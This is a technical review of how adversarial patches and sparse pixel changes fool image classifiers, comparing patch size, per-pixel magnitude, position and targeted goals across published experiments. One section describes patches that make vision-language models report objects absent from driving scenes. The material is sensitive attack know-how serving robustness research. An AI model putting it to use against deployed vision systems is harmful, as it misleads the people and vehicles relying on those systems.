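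For patches, the gradient account is the more useful of the two because it specifies how the required size of the change depends on the patch's area. Godfrey and colleagues derived a formula from one of the geometric theories and found that, for L2 and L-infinity limits, it didn't depend on the number of changeable dimensions. They don't call this a refutation, because the theory rests on a chain of inequalities that other approximations might alter.

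### Where linearity runs out

This assumes that the gradient at the original image still describes how the network responds after the change. That may be reasonable for a change of 1/255, but a small patch can need changes of 100/255 or more, and the gradient can be quite different that far from the original image.

A circle shows how badly the linear estimate can fail. Suppose the wrong class occupies a disc of radius 1 around the point (0, 0), the image sits at (3, 2), and the attacker can only move horizontally. Let g be half the squared distance from the centre, minus one half, so that g is zero on the circle. At the starting point g is 6 and its horizontal gradient is 3, so the linear estimate is that moving 2 units to the left will be enough. But no horizontal move works, because every point on that line is at least 2 units from the centre. An attacker free to move in both directions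 could reach the disc. Dohmatob and colleagues use a ball in many dimensions to make the same point, that any general guarantee for a restricted attacker needs some limit on the size of the change.

The proofs for nonlinear classifiers therefore limit how sharply the boundary can bend. Fawzi and colleagues measure the bending by the radius of the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it. For an attack on m of d dimensions, their square-root law holds to within a factor of about 1.5 if this radius is at least 5d/m times the shortest distance to the boundary. That is 5 times for an attack on all dimensions, 500 times for an attack on 1% of them and 1,250 times for 0.4%.

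Dohmatob and colleagues instead limit how quickly the gradient may change, and find the same dependence on size. Shrinking the subspace to a random 1% of the dimensions makes the required L2 change ten times larger, but it also cuts the largest change that their simplest bound covers to a tenth, so the guarantees are weakest for the smallest regions. Fawzi and colleagues think their own condition may hold even at a thousandth of the dimensions, based on two-dimensional slices through the boundary, but they concede that such slices don't measure the curvature in the theorem.

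Many image classifiers are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into pieces and the network is exactly linear within each. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) computed every piece along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version, using small networks for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. The line crossed many pieces, whereas the linear explanation, taken literally, would put both ends in the same one. The gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. For an ordinarily trained digit network, the adversarial direction also crossed more pieces per unit of length than a random direction did, by a median factor of 1.36. These were dense perturbations, which move each colour value much less than a small patch has to.

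Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the basic assumption of Goodfellow and colleagues is false. That seems right for individual images, since one gradient shouldn't be expected to predict exactly how large a patch's change must be. But the scaling law can hold under a weaker assumption. The total change in g always equals the sum, over all altered colour values, of each value's change times its average gradient along the path. The linear formula therefore becomes exact if this average replaces the gradient at the starting point. The trade-off keeps its form as long as the average stays roughly the same while the region shrinks and the changes grow.

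If the average shifts, the required change shifts too. In the worked example, the 1% region needs an ε of 0.4. If the network responds only half as strongly as the pixels change, the required ε rises to 0.8. At a quarter of the response it rises to 1.6, which is more than any image allows. The shift can also favour the attacker, because an iterative attack recomputes the gradient at every step and can move towards colours that the network responds to more strongly.

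Measurements of the boundary's shape suggest whether the linear estimate is too high or too low. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured curvature around CIFAR-10 images. At every point they examined, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. For ordinarily trained networks, it tended to curve away on average. An attacker confined to a patch usually can't take the shortest route to the boundary and meets it off to one side, where a boundary that curves away is further from the image than a flat one. The linear estimate may therefore be somewhat too low for such networks. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, made the boundary flatter.

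Paiton and colleagues also found that the decision boundary curves much more in directions chosen by an attack than in random ones. A network can therefore follow the square-root law closely in random subspaces, where its boundary is nearly flat, and still depart from it when an attacker chooses the region carefully. The valid pixel range limited these perturbations too, even though they could change every pixel. In some of the subspaces for ordinarily trained networks, up to 60% of the sampled directions did not reach the boundary within that range.

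## Do real ImageNet classifiers show the trade-off?

Real ImageNet classifiers show the trade-off when the attacker changes colour values scattered at random over the image. On an ordinary ImageNet network, halving the number of values the attacker can change and doubling the limit on how much each can change leaves the success rate almost the same. There is less evidence for compact patches, because most experiments vary only the size of the patch or only the size of the change.

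### Random colour values

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* tests the scaling law most directly. Godfrey and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 10,000 random ImageNet validation images. They combined eight limits on how many colour values the attack could change with eight limits on the size of the change, both spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. For each image and each of the 64 combinations, they picked a new random set of colour values and ran 16 steps of PGD on only those values.

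An attack counted as successful whenever the network's final answer was wrong, even if it had been wrong before the attack. The ResNet-50 was right on about 73% of unaltered images, so the success curves start at about 27%. A success rate of 60% therefore means that the attack turned about 45% of the right answers into wrong ones.

Under an L-infinity limit, each set size gave its own curve of success against ε, and the curves for smaller sets lay further to the right. When Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against ε times k/d instead, the curves became almost identical. Under an L2 limit, the same happened with ε times the square root of k/d. Both results also held on finer grids, with 32 set sizes and 32 limits, for a small network trained on handwritten digits and a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10. The paper shows the match in plots and gives no measure of fit, so modest departures from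 the law would be hard to spot.

The ImageNet results under an L1 limit are less clear. Success fell at the largest budgets, probably because the optimiser was failing.

For a fixed ε, the success rate dropped markedly only when the attacker could change fewer than about 10% of the colour values. That figure probably reflects the limits on ε in the experiment as much as anything about the network, because the scaling law has no special point at 10%. Under the law, cutting the set to a tenth has the same effect as cutting ε to a tenth for an attack on the whole image. If the original ε was more than ten times what most images needed, the success rate changes little. Suppose most images need a change of 1/255 when every value can move. An attacker with a limit of 16/255 can then lose access to up to 94% of the values before most attacks start to fail, while one with a limit of 4/255 can lose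 access to only 75%.

Godfrey and colleagues suggest using the law to extrapolate. A tester who has measured how well dense attacks work at various limits could estimate the risk from an attacker who controls only a tenth of the inputs, without running a second experiment. The extrapolation must eventually fail for very small sets, because the valid pixel range caps ε. In the ImageNet experiment, the attack worked poorly on the smallest sets even at the largest limits.

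The extrapolation is less certain to work for patches. A random 1% of the colour values in a 224 by 224 image is 1,505 values. Each pixel's three colours are drawn separately, so these values belong to about 3% of the pixels, all over the picture. A patch with roughly as many values is a single 22 by 22 square, whose share of the gradient is much less predictable. The law might still hold for squares on average over many positions, but individual images would probably depart from it more. The attacks were also all untargeted, and the networks had no adversarial training.

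### When the attacker can spread the change

If attacks need large changes because they are confined to a few pixels, an attack that can use the whole image shouldn't need them. In October 2026, Shirian and colleagues tested this with the capped L1 attacks described in the first section, using caps from 64/255 down to 2/255. For each attack and network, they looked for the smallest cap that preserved at least 95% of the attack's uncapped success.

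A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 settings with ordinarily trained networks. Six of these settings used ImageNet. The test set had one image from each of the 1,000 classes. The attacks used only the images that the network classified correctly, 766 for a ResNet-50 and 800 for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The total budget was 20, which would let an attacker move 20 colour values across their full range or all 150,528 values by about 0.03/255 each.

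| Network | Attack | Tightest cap | Success without cap | Success with cap | Effective support grew by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 89.0% | 85.0% | 8.4 |
| ResNet-50 | SLIDE | 8/255 | 86.3% | 83.4% | 2.0 |
| ResNet-50 | FMN-L1 | 8/255 | 89.7% | 88.8% | 3.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | APGD-L1 | 4/255 | 63.5% | 67.3% | 7.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | SLIDE | 8/255 | 71.1% | 68.3% | 1.6 |
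| ViT-B/16 | FMN-L1 | 16/255 | 76.0% | 74.0% | 2.7 |

Effective support estimates how many colour values share the change. It is the square of the L1 size divided by the square of the L2 size. Four equal changes of 0.1 have an effective support of 4. If one value changes by 0.37 and three others by 0.01, the total is the same but the effective support is only 1.2. The last column therefore shows that the capped attacks made up for smaller changes by altering more values. (APGD-L1 did better on ViT-B/16 with the cap than without it, which can only mean that the uncapped search was poor, since every capped perturbation is also a legal uncapped one.)

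A capped attack might also look less concentrated because it uses less of its budget. To rule this out, Shirian and colleagues took each image on which the capped attack had succeeded and ran the uncapped attack with the same total change. For APGD-L1 on the ResNet-50, removing the cap raised the median peak from 4/255 to about 117/255 and reduced the median effective support from 1,770 values to 215. The uncapped attack succeeded on 97% of these images, so the two ways of distributing the same total were about equally effective. This resembles the linear example, where the total change stayed at 602 whatever the area.

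An attack with a low cap on the change per pixel works only if the attacker can compensate by changing other pixels. In a control on 4,750 CIFAR-10 images, Shirian and colleagues computed uncapped perturbations and then clipped them to 16/255. For FMN-L1, the success rate was 3.8% after clipping, compared with 91.9% when the cap applied from the start. For APGD-L1, the rates were 46.7% and 92.2%. A patch attacker likewise cannot compensate by changing pixels outside the patch, but can adjust the pixels inside it. The clipping test exaggerates the difficulty because it made no such adjustment to the remaining changes.

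So large changes are mostly unnecessary when the attacker can use the whole image, and become necessary when the attack is confined to a patch. Confinement also restricts which values the attacker can change, as well as how many. The capped APGD-L1 attack on the ResNet-50 typically put 85% of its total change into the most heavily altered 1% of colour values, and practically all of it into 5%. That 1% is about as many values as a 22 by 22 patch contains, yet none of them moved by more than 4/255. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, which spread the gradient evenly, changing 1% of the image required 102/255. This suggests that choosing the most sensitive values helps at least as much as having many of them. A patch attacker can choose where to put the square, but has to work with whatever values are inside it.

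Some attacks do rely on larger changes. When Shirian and colleagues required attacks to keep 99% of their original success instead of 95%, the median cap over the 18 settings rose from 8/255 to 32/255. Reducing the total budget from 20 to 10 raised the required cap in ten of the 18 settings and lowered it in none. For APGD-L1 on the ResNet-50, the cap rose from 4/255 to 16/255. An attacker with a smaller budget probably has to concentrate the change on the most sensitive values.

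Adversarially trained networks gave mixed results. On an ImageNet transformer trained to resist small dense changes, APGD-L1 couldn't keep 95% of its success under any of the caps, but SLIDE kept all of its success with a cap of 4/255. Taken alone, the APGD-L1 result would fit the idea that the training blocked small changes and left only large ones. Given SLIDE's result, the APGD-L1 result may reflect the attacks more than the network.

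### What experiments on patches have varied

Researchers often assume that patches need large changes. Tu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic and Semantic Descriptions of Image Manifolds and Their Applications*, state that patch attacks change the affected pixels more than L-infinity attacks do, so they remove the limit on how far their defence may correct a pixel. Their experiment uses one patch size, 16 by 32 pixels on the forehead in photographs of faces, and doesn't compare the magnitudes of changes. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, go further and argue that targeted patches can't work without unbounded changes.

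Several experiments vary the size of the patch. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2025) trains a neural network to generate patches that look realistic and fool the classifier. Against a ResNet on ImageNet, both the overall success rate and the rate of reaching the target class rose steadily as the patches grew from 8 by 8 to 128 by 128 pixels. Both rates were close to 100% for patches of 64 by 64 pixels or larger. A 64 by 64 patch would cover 8% of a 224 by 224 image.

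Fendley, Lennon and colleagues (2020), in *Jacks of All Trades, Masters Of None*, found that the success of universal patches depends on size in a similar way. They computed patches for 100 target classes on a ResNet-50 and pasted each onto 512 test images at random positions. Success fell steeply once the patch's side was less than 30% of the image's side (9% of its area). This threshold is probably close to the 10% in the random-value experiment only by coincidence, since making a universal patch that produces one chosen class is much harder than an untargeted attack on a single image.

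Size sweeps like these confirm that larger patches work better. They can't show how much more each pixel would have to change to make up for a smaller patch, because neither experiment also varied how much each pixel was allowed to change.

In the comparison described in the first section, Karmon and colleagues instead kept the patch area at about 2% and let pixel values go outside the valid range. They computed universal patches for 14 target classes and placed each in the bottom right corner of 100 new images.

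| Result | Any values allowed | Values from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The network drops the original label | 100% | 78.9% |
| The target becomes the top label | 89% | 74.1% |
| The target has a probability of at least 90% | 43% | 28.3% |

The first two rows also show how the patches failed. With the valid patches, the classifier kept the original label in 21.1% of cases and chose a third class in only 4.8%. The unrestricted patches always changed the label, though not always to the target. This is what we would expect if the valid range were the main obstacle at this patch size. However, two ranges are too few to calculate how much larger the pixel changes must be to make up for a smaller patch. A patch made for a single image might also need less area than these universal ones.

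### Semi-transparent patches

Fendley and colleagues went on to vary size and magnitude together, though they were interested in making patches less obtrusive. Instead of a mask of zeros and ones, they used opacities between 0 and 1, so that the attacked image is

x′ = M * p + (1 − M) * x

where M is the opacity at each pixel. The change to the image is then M * (p − x). Since p and x both lie between 0 and 1, an opacity of 0.3 prevents any colour value from changing by more than 0.3. Opacity is therefore a per-pixel magnitude limit that can differ from one pixel to the next.

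The optimiser adjusted the opacities along with the colours. A penalty on the average opacity was strong at first and weakened whenever the attack had been succeeding for a while. Each patch's side was 40% to 50% as long as the image's, so the patch covered 16% to 25% of the image. For each one, Fendley and colleagues also computed a smaller, fully opaque patch with the same obtrusiveness score. The published formula for this score divides the summed opacity by the patch's own area, which would give every opaque patch a score of 1. The matching makes sense only if the formula divides both patches' summed opacities by the same area, such as that of the whole image. On that reading, a patch that covers 20% of the image at an average opacity of 0.3 has the same score as an opaque patch that covers 6%.

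The larger, fainter patches did better overall than the small opaque ones for easy, medium and difficult target classes. The linear account predicts a tie if the gradient is spread evenly, because equal total opacity gives the attacker the same total room for change, however it is distributed. One possible explanation is that the network responds less than proportionally to large changes, in which case small patches would need even larger changes than the linear estimate suggests.

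But the comparison wasn't quite even. The optimiser could make the large patches opaque where that helped most and nearly clear elsewhere, so it could effectively choose pixels as well as colours, which it couldn't do for the opaque patches. The opaque patches also got only 500 rounds of optimisation, while the large ones got 1,200, although Fendley and colleagues report that 500 were enough for the opaque patches to converge. The experiment therefore shows that a larger area can make up for a smaller change per pixel, but not how much of the advantage comes from the area itself.

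### Size and magnitude on vision-language models

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) varied the size of compact patches and the limit on how much each pixel could change, but one at a time. They tried to make models that describe images in words report an object, such as a stop sign, that was not in the driving scene. They computed the patches on other networks and tested them on 100 images of 1,600 by 900 pixels. One set of tests used three patch sizes at a limit of 16/255, and the other used five limits at a size of 120 by 120 pixels, or 1% of the image. The table below combines the two sets, averages the success rates over the four models and sorts the rows by the product of area and limit, which should determine the success rate if the scaling law holds.

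| Patch size | Area | Limit, in steps of 1/255 | Area in % × limit | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 by 120 | 1.00% | 4 | 4 | 13% |
| 120 by 120 | 1.00% | 8 | 8 | 25% |
| 90 by 90 | 0.56% | 16 | 9 | 26% |
| 120 by 120 | 1.00% | 16 | 16 | 30% |
| 150 by 150 | 1.56% | 16 | 25 | 33% |
| 120 by 120 | 1.00% | 32 | 32 | 32% |
| 120 by 120 | 1.00% | 64 | 64 | 34% |

The success rate follows the product fairly well. The 90 by 90 patch with a limit of 16 did about as well as the 120 by 120 patch with a limit of 8, as the law predicts. But the test used only 100 images, so differences of a few points mean little, and the largest patch has less than three times the area of the smallest. Above a product of about 25 the success rate barely rises, so the last three rows don't distinguish the law from many alternatives. A patch computed on one network and tested on another may also fail for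 reasons unrelated to its size or magnitude.

### The missing grid

Nobody appears to have tested compact patches on an ImageNet classifier across many sizes of square, with many magnitude limits for each size. The CIFAR-10 sweep by Arvinte and colleagues, described earlier, varied the limit but did not separate its effect from that of the patch's area. Godfrey and colleagues varied both the number of values changed and the magnitude limit, but the values were scattered rather than grouped in a patch.

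Compute is unlikely to be the reason. The ResNet-50 experiment comes to about 10 million gradient steps for each type of limit (64 combinations × 10,000 images × 16 steps). Replacing the random sets with randomly placed squares would change only the mask. Small patches probably need more than 16 steps, but 200 steps on 1,000 images for each combination would take only 12.8 million.

Such an experiment would show whether halving a square's side quadruples the magnitude needed for a given success rate, as the scaling law implies.

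## Does it matter where the changed pixels lie?

An L0 budget of k pixels limits how many pixels change, but not where they lie or whether they touch. Both make a large difference. About a hundred well-chosen, scattered pixels are enough to fool an ordinary ImageNet network on nearly every photograph. A single square seems to need several times as many pixels, and a square that works in one place may fail in another. The scaling law describes pixels picked at random, so it covers neither effect.

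### Scattered pixels and blocks

Attacks that limit only the number of changed pixels tend to scatter their changes, because each changed pixel counts the same whether or not it touches another. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues, 2025) gets connected regions by sliding a window over the image and counting the positions at which it contains at least one changed pixel. If an 8 by 8 window moves one pixel at a time, a lone changed pixel falls inside it at 64 positions. Two changed pixels far apart account for 128 positions, but two neighbours account for only 72, so an attack that minimises this count puts its changes side by side.

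Nemcovsky and colleagues tested how keeping the changed pixels together affects an attack. They ran their trimming attack with single pixels, 2 by 2 blocks and 4 by 4 blocks, and compared the results at equal numbers of changed pixels. On a standard ResNet-50 and on Inception v3, single pixels worked best and 4 by 4 blocks worst. With 128 or more changed pixels, the attack with single pixels changed the label of every image on both networks. Those 128 pixels make up 0.26% of the image for the ResNet-50 and 0.14% for Inception v3, which takes larger images.

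The order of the three results is unsurprising. Any arrangement of 4 by 4 blocks is also an arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, which is also a set of single pixels, so a perfect attack could never do worse with smaller blocks. The size of the gap is more informative, but the paper shows it only as curves. The 2 by 2 blocks did about as well as the best earlier attack on single pixels, so grouping pixels at this scale weakens the attack about as much as using an older search method does. None of the tests used one large square.

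Success with 0.26% of the pixels is consistent with the earlier worked example, in which no region smaller than 0.4% of the image could close the margin and the realistic minimum was 0.8%, because that example spread the gradient evenly. An attacker who chooses the pixels only has to find 128 that together hold 0.8% of the gradient, about three times an equal share. The attack also has no magnitude limit, so each chosen pixel can move to the end of its range. A random 0.26% of the pixels would probably fail on most images, as the smallest random sets did in the experiment of Godfrey and colleagues.

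### How few pixels are enough

Newer attacks need even fewer pixels. *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2025) replaces the count of changed colour values with a smooth formula that gradient descent can minimise. A change of size c adds c²/(c² + 0.001) to the total, so a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack also resets the smallest changes to zero after every step.

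*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes a random search over whole pixels. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to propose swapping some of the changed pixels for new ones, and sets each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1. It keeps the swap only if the classifier's margin shrinks.

| Attack | Network | Budget | Share of the image | Images still classified correctly |
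|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cinà and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 24 colour values | 0.02% | 17.4% |
| | | 50 colour values | 0.03% | 4.1% |
| | | 100 colour values | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| *Propose with the Gradient* | ResNet-50 | 20 pixels | 0.04% | 17.2% |
| | | 50 pixels | 0.10% | 3.3% |
| | | 100 pixels | 0.20% | 0.9% |

Each test used 1,000 ImageNet images, and the last column is a share of all 1,000, including those the network misclassified before the attack. The two halves of the table look alike but use different units, since each pixel has three colour values.

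Cinà and colleagues also report that the median image needed 5 changed values on the ResNet-18. This figure makes the network look weaker than it is, because images the network already misclassified count as needing no change. If the network gets about 30% of images wrong, as is usual for a ResNet-18, then changing 5 values is enough to fool it on only about 29% of the images it gets right.

Results like these also depend on how well the attack searches. With 50 pixels on the ResNet-50, an older version of PGD for scattered pixels left 48.2% of images correctly classified, compared with 5.7% for σ-zero and 3.3% for the newer random search.

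The attack checks every swap because the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of fully changing one pixel. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measures this on five ImageNet networks by pausing the search and trying every possible additional pixel. The correlation between the predicted and actual change in the margin was between −0.21 and 0.04, so the predictions were close to worthless. When the attack accepted every proposed swap, the share of images that survived rose by 9 to 24 percentage points.

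Because of curvature, predictions can be much worse for one large change than for many small ones. The predicted effect grows in proportion to the change, while the largest possible error grows with the square of the change. Reducing a change from the full range to 1/255 of it makes the predicted effect 255 times smaller and the largest possible error about 65,000 times smaller.

This weakens the linear account as a way of picking individual pixels, but its assumption that the effects of different pixels add up held much better. The measured effect of adding one pixel plus that of removing another correlated at 0.95 or more with the measured effect of doing both at once. The trade-off between how many pixels change and how much each changes depends on the effects adding up, and doesn't require the gradient at the start to predict each pixel's contribution.

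### Moving a patch across the image

PatchMap, the dataset behind *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, is the largest test of position. It covers ten universal patches, each made for a different target class, pasted at every second position across and down on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The 25 by 25 and 10 by 10 patches are shrunken copies of the 50 by 50 ones, so they were not optimised for their size. The network is a standard ResNet-50, and a patch succeeds if it changes the network's correct label to any other.

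The full design would take about 19 billion runs of the network. The paper reports about 110 million, so its results probably come from a small part of the design. It gives the success rate at the best position in each image for two of the patches:

| Patch | 50 by 50 (5.0% of the image) | 25 by 25 (1.2%) | 10 by 10 (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 84% | 79% | 69% |
| Guitar | 94% | 82% | 71% |

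A patch shrunk to a twenty-fifth of its area keeps most of its effect when the attacker can try every position. At the most damaging position, the 10 by 10 copies lowered the probability of the correct class by 45 to 48 percentage points on average, compared with 62 to 71 for the full-sized patches. But with thousands of attempts per image, even a weak patch has many chances to succeed, and some photographs lie so close to a decision boundary that an ordinary grey square might change their label.

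Some patches depend on position more than others. The 50 by 50 guitar patch fooled the network on more images than the plate patch of the same size when each had to work at only a small share of the positions in an image. The plate patch did better when they had to work at more than about 40% of the positions.

An attacker who can't query the network has to guess a good position. The paper tests a method that uses a separate segmentation network, which estimates how likely each pixel is to belong to an object rather than the background. The method puts the patch where it covers the most object. For the 50 by 50 plate patch, the success rates were:

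| Network | Fixed offset from the centre | Random position | Over the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 32% | 39% | 46% |
| ResNet-18 | 46% | 57% | 63% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 41% | 48% | 55% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 35% | 37% | 43% |

Covering the object gained 6 or 7 points over a random position on each of these networks. For two other patches, tested on the first three networks, the gain was 4 or 5 points. With a 10 by 10 patch on the ResNet-18, success rose from 18% to 27%. (The paper says that this patch covers 2% of the image, but 100 of 50,176 pixels is 0.2%.)

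The object's location only roughly predicts where a patch will work best, though. On the ResNet-50, the plate patch succeeded 39% of the time at random positions, 46% over the object and 84% at the best position. In maps of individual images, the most vulnerable positions are mostly on the object, but much of the object is not especially vulnerable.

A patch over the object also hides part of it, and PatchMap has no control with a blank patch to separate this from the effect of the adversarial colours. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) show in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images* that hiding the right pixels can be enough to cause misclassification. They used the network's activations to find the region that contributed most to the correct class on CIFAR-10 images. Blackening this region lowered the accuracy of several networks by at least 60 percentage points,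 while blackening everything else lowered it by at most 3.

However, the region may have been very large. Qian and colleagues describe it as the smaller part of the image, but their CIFAR-10 attack, which is meant to stay inside such regions, changed an average of 2,333 of the 3,072 colour values. The largest change in their ImageNet attack was only 0.08, but the attack altered about 98,000 values, roughly 13 times as many as a 50 by 50 patch contains. The ImageNet result is therefore weak evidence of how much a good position can reduce the change that a small patch needs.

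Patches can also work without covering the object. Karmon and colleagues tried their unrestricted universal patches, which covered about 2% of the image, at every second position on 100 new images. On average over 14 target classes, the network stopped predicting the original label at 97% of positions and gave the target class a probability of at least 90% at 83% of positions. In the corner test described earlier, the same patches produced that probability in only 43% of cases. Corners may therefore be poor positions for a targeted patch, although the two tests may have used different images.

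### What compactness costs

In the experiments of Croce and colleagues described earlier, attacks on the VGG network succeeded about 98% of the time with either 50 scattered pixels or a 20 by 20 square. The square contains 400 pixels, so it took about eight times as many pixels to get a similar result. This factor is approximate because the two attacks used different search methods.

The linear account suggests why the location of the changed pixels matters. Suppose eight pixels in a row have gradients of size 9, 1, 2, 8, 1, 7, 1 and 1, the margin is 8, and the attacker may change three pixels.

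| Three pixels | Total gradient | Change needed per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| The three most sensitive | 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 | 0.33 |
| The best three in a row | 8 + 1 + 7 = 16 | 0.50 |
| Three at random, on average | 11.25 | 0.71 |
| The worst three in a row | 1 + 7 + 1 = 9 | 0.89 |

The best run of three adjacent pixels includes one with a gradient of 1, because that pixel lies between those with gradients of 8 and 7. A square patch has the same problem in two dimensions, because it also includes any pixels between the sensitive ones.

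How much weaker an attack becomes when the changed pixels must form a square, rather than being scattered, depends on whether sensitive pixels cluster. They probably do, since neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object and feed into the same filters in the network. Clustering helps an attacker who can choose the position, because a good square then contains many sensitive pixels, but it makes a random position riskier. If the gradient sizes of 2,500 scattered pixels vary independently, with a standard deviation about equal to their mean, their total typically differs from its expected value by 2%. If the gradient sizes instead rise and fall together in blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, a 50 by 50 square contains only 25 independent blocks, and its total typically differs by 20%. This would help to explain why success depends so much on position.

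Clustering could also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because changes to neighbouring pixels may partly duplicate each other's effect inside the network. The finding that the effects of pixels add up doesn't rule this out, since it isn't about neighbouring pixels in particular.

These explanations are inferences. The experiments measured success rates for different shapes and positions, but not how gradients vary from one pixel to the next. Nemcovsky and colleagues suggest only that larger blocks may leave the attack fewer options.

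Gradients can also differ in sign between neighbouring pixels. In the linear account, this doesn't weaken the attack as long as the attacker can set every pixel separately, raising one and lowering the next, but it becomes a problem for the attacker when the patch moves. If the signs alternated perfectly from pixel to pixel, a patch that reduced the margin by 4 in the right place would increase it by about 4 when shifted one pixel to the side.

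The image-specific patches of Karmon and colleagues, whose values could lie outside the valid range, were similarly fragile and failed after a shift of a single pixel. The shifted 42 by 42 square still covered 98% of the same pixels, so the sensitivity of the region can hardly have changed. But the shift did change how the patch's colours lined up with the network's response to each pixel, which suggests that this response varies over very short distances. Part of the effect may come from Inception v3's first layer, which moves its filters two pixels at a time, so a shift of one pixel also changes how the patch lines up with the filters.

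## Why does forcing a chosen label cost more?

A targeted attack has to make one particular class score higher than all the others, while an untargeted attack succeeds with whichever wrong label is easiest to reach. Any change that forces a chosen wrong label also causes an error, so on a given image and region, a targeted attack never needs a smaller change than an untargeted one. In ImageNet experiments, attackers have typically changed three to nine times as many pixels to force a chosen label as to cause any error.

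### Overtaking every other class

In the toy network from the first section, banana has a logit of 5, toaster 3 and snail 1. Suppose the attacker can change two colour values. Raising the first by 1 would add 12 to toaster and 10 to snail. Raising the second by 1 would add 6 to snail and nothing to the others. Banana responds to neither. The smallest changes that produce a tie are:

| Goal | First value | Second value | Banana | Toaster | Snail | Largest change |
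|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any class ties with banana | +0.17 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| Snail ties with banana | +0.25 | +0.25 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Snail ties with toaster | −0.25 | +0.25 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Snail ties with both | +0.17 | +0.39 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.39 |

A change of 0.25 is enough to raise snail's score to match either banana's or toaster's, but matching both takes a change of 0.39. Increasing the first value raises snail's score relative to banana's but lowers it relative to toaster's, so the attacker has to rely more on the second value. In an ImageNet network, the chosen label's score has to exceed those of 999 other labels, although most of them start too low to matter.

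A targeted attack therefore needs a loss that keeps track of whichever rival is currently in front. Carlini and Wagner minimise

max(highest other logit − target's logit, −κ)

where κ is the lead that the attacker wants the target to have. With κ at 0, the loss stops falling as soon as the target draws level with its strongest rival. A larger κ keeps the attack going until the target is ahead by that amount.

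The other reason a chosen label is harder to force is that a randomly chosen target usually starts with a much lower logit than the correct class. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 90% and spreads the remaining 10% evenly over the other 999 classes, the correct class's logit is 9.1 higher than each of the others. In practice the 10% mostly goes to a few similar classes, so the gap to the most likely wrong class is smaller than 9.1, and the gap to a random class may be larger.

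The earlier worked example had an untargeted margin of 2. Suppose the margin for the chosen target is 8, which means that the network considers the correct class about 3,000 times as probable as the target. If the gradient still has an L1 size of 500, spread evenly over the image, every entry in the old table grows fourfold:

| Area fraction | Gradient inside (L1) | Per-pixel magnitude | In steps of 1/255 |
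|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 0.016 | 4 |
| 14% | 70 | 0.11 | 29 |
| 5% | 25 | 0.32 | 82 |
| 1.6% | 8 | 1 | 255 |
| 1% | 5 | 1.6 | impossible |

An untargeted attack on 1% of this image needed to change pixel values by two fifths of the valid range. A targeted attack on the same region would need to change them by 1.6 times the whole range, so it fails. The targeted attack needs at least 1.6% of the image, or about 28 by 28 pixels. If values can move only half the range on average, that minimum doubles to 3.2%, or about 40 by 40 pixels.

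If colour values could leave the valid range, changing very few of them would be enough even for a targeted attack. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) argue that an attacker should be able to set the score of every class in a network with m classes by changing about m inputs. Setting every score is harder than putting one class on top. Close to any given image, a piecewise linear network is exactly linear, so setting m scores means solving m linear equations, and m adjustable inputs usually supply enough unknowns. Their method takes many small steps of this kind and changes the same inputs each time. The extra steps don't increase the L0 count, because L0 counts each changed input only once.

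On handwritten digits, which have ten classes, Shamir and colleagues found a set of 11 pixels that could be changed to make the classifier read a digit as any other with high confidence. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so by the same reasoning it would need changes to about 1,000 colour values, or 0.7% of those in an image. However, the argument lets each value change by any amount, and for real patches the limit on that change is the main obstacle.

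Shamir and colleagues also note that the geometric theories mentioned earlier, in which most images lie near a decision boundary, explain only untargeted attacks. An image near a boundary is close to the class on the other side, which is unlikely to be the one the attacker wants.

### The cost in pixels

Carlini and Wagner measured the smallest changes they could find on 1,000 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. Their attacks always succeeded, so the averages aren't skewed by leaving out failed attempts.

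| Measure (average) | Any wrong label | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, in pixels | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| L-infinity | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

(The paper's table calls the last column "least likely", while its text describes estimating the hardest case from 100 randomly chosen classes.)

Forcing a randomly chosen label required three times the L2 change of an untargeted attack, close to the fourfold increase in the worked example. The L-infinity change grew by only half, but this probably understates the difference, because the untargeted attack was making the smallest change an image file can store.

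The number of pixels grew much faster, by a factor of 8.5 for a random target and more than 100 for the hardest. This makes sense if the attack uses the most sensitive pixels first. The eight pixels in the previous section had gradients of 9, 8, 7, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1 when sorted by size. If each can change by 1, a margin of 9 takes one pixel, a margin of 18 takes three and a margin of 27 takes five. As the margin grows, the attack has to use less sensitive pixels, so it needs more of them. A square patch can't cover only the most sensitive pixels, so its area should grow more nearly in proportion to the margin.

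Two other studies found similar results. Croce and colleagues tested both goals with scattered pixels and with squares, using a random target for each image. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) placed small textured patches on images and used reinforcement learning to choose the textures and positions.

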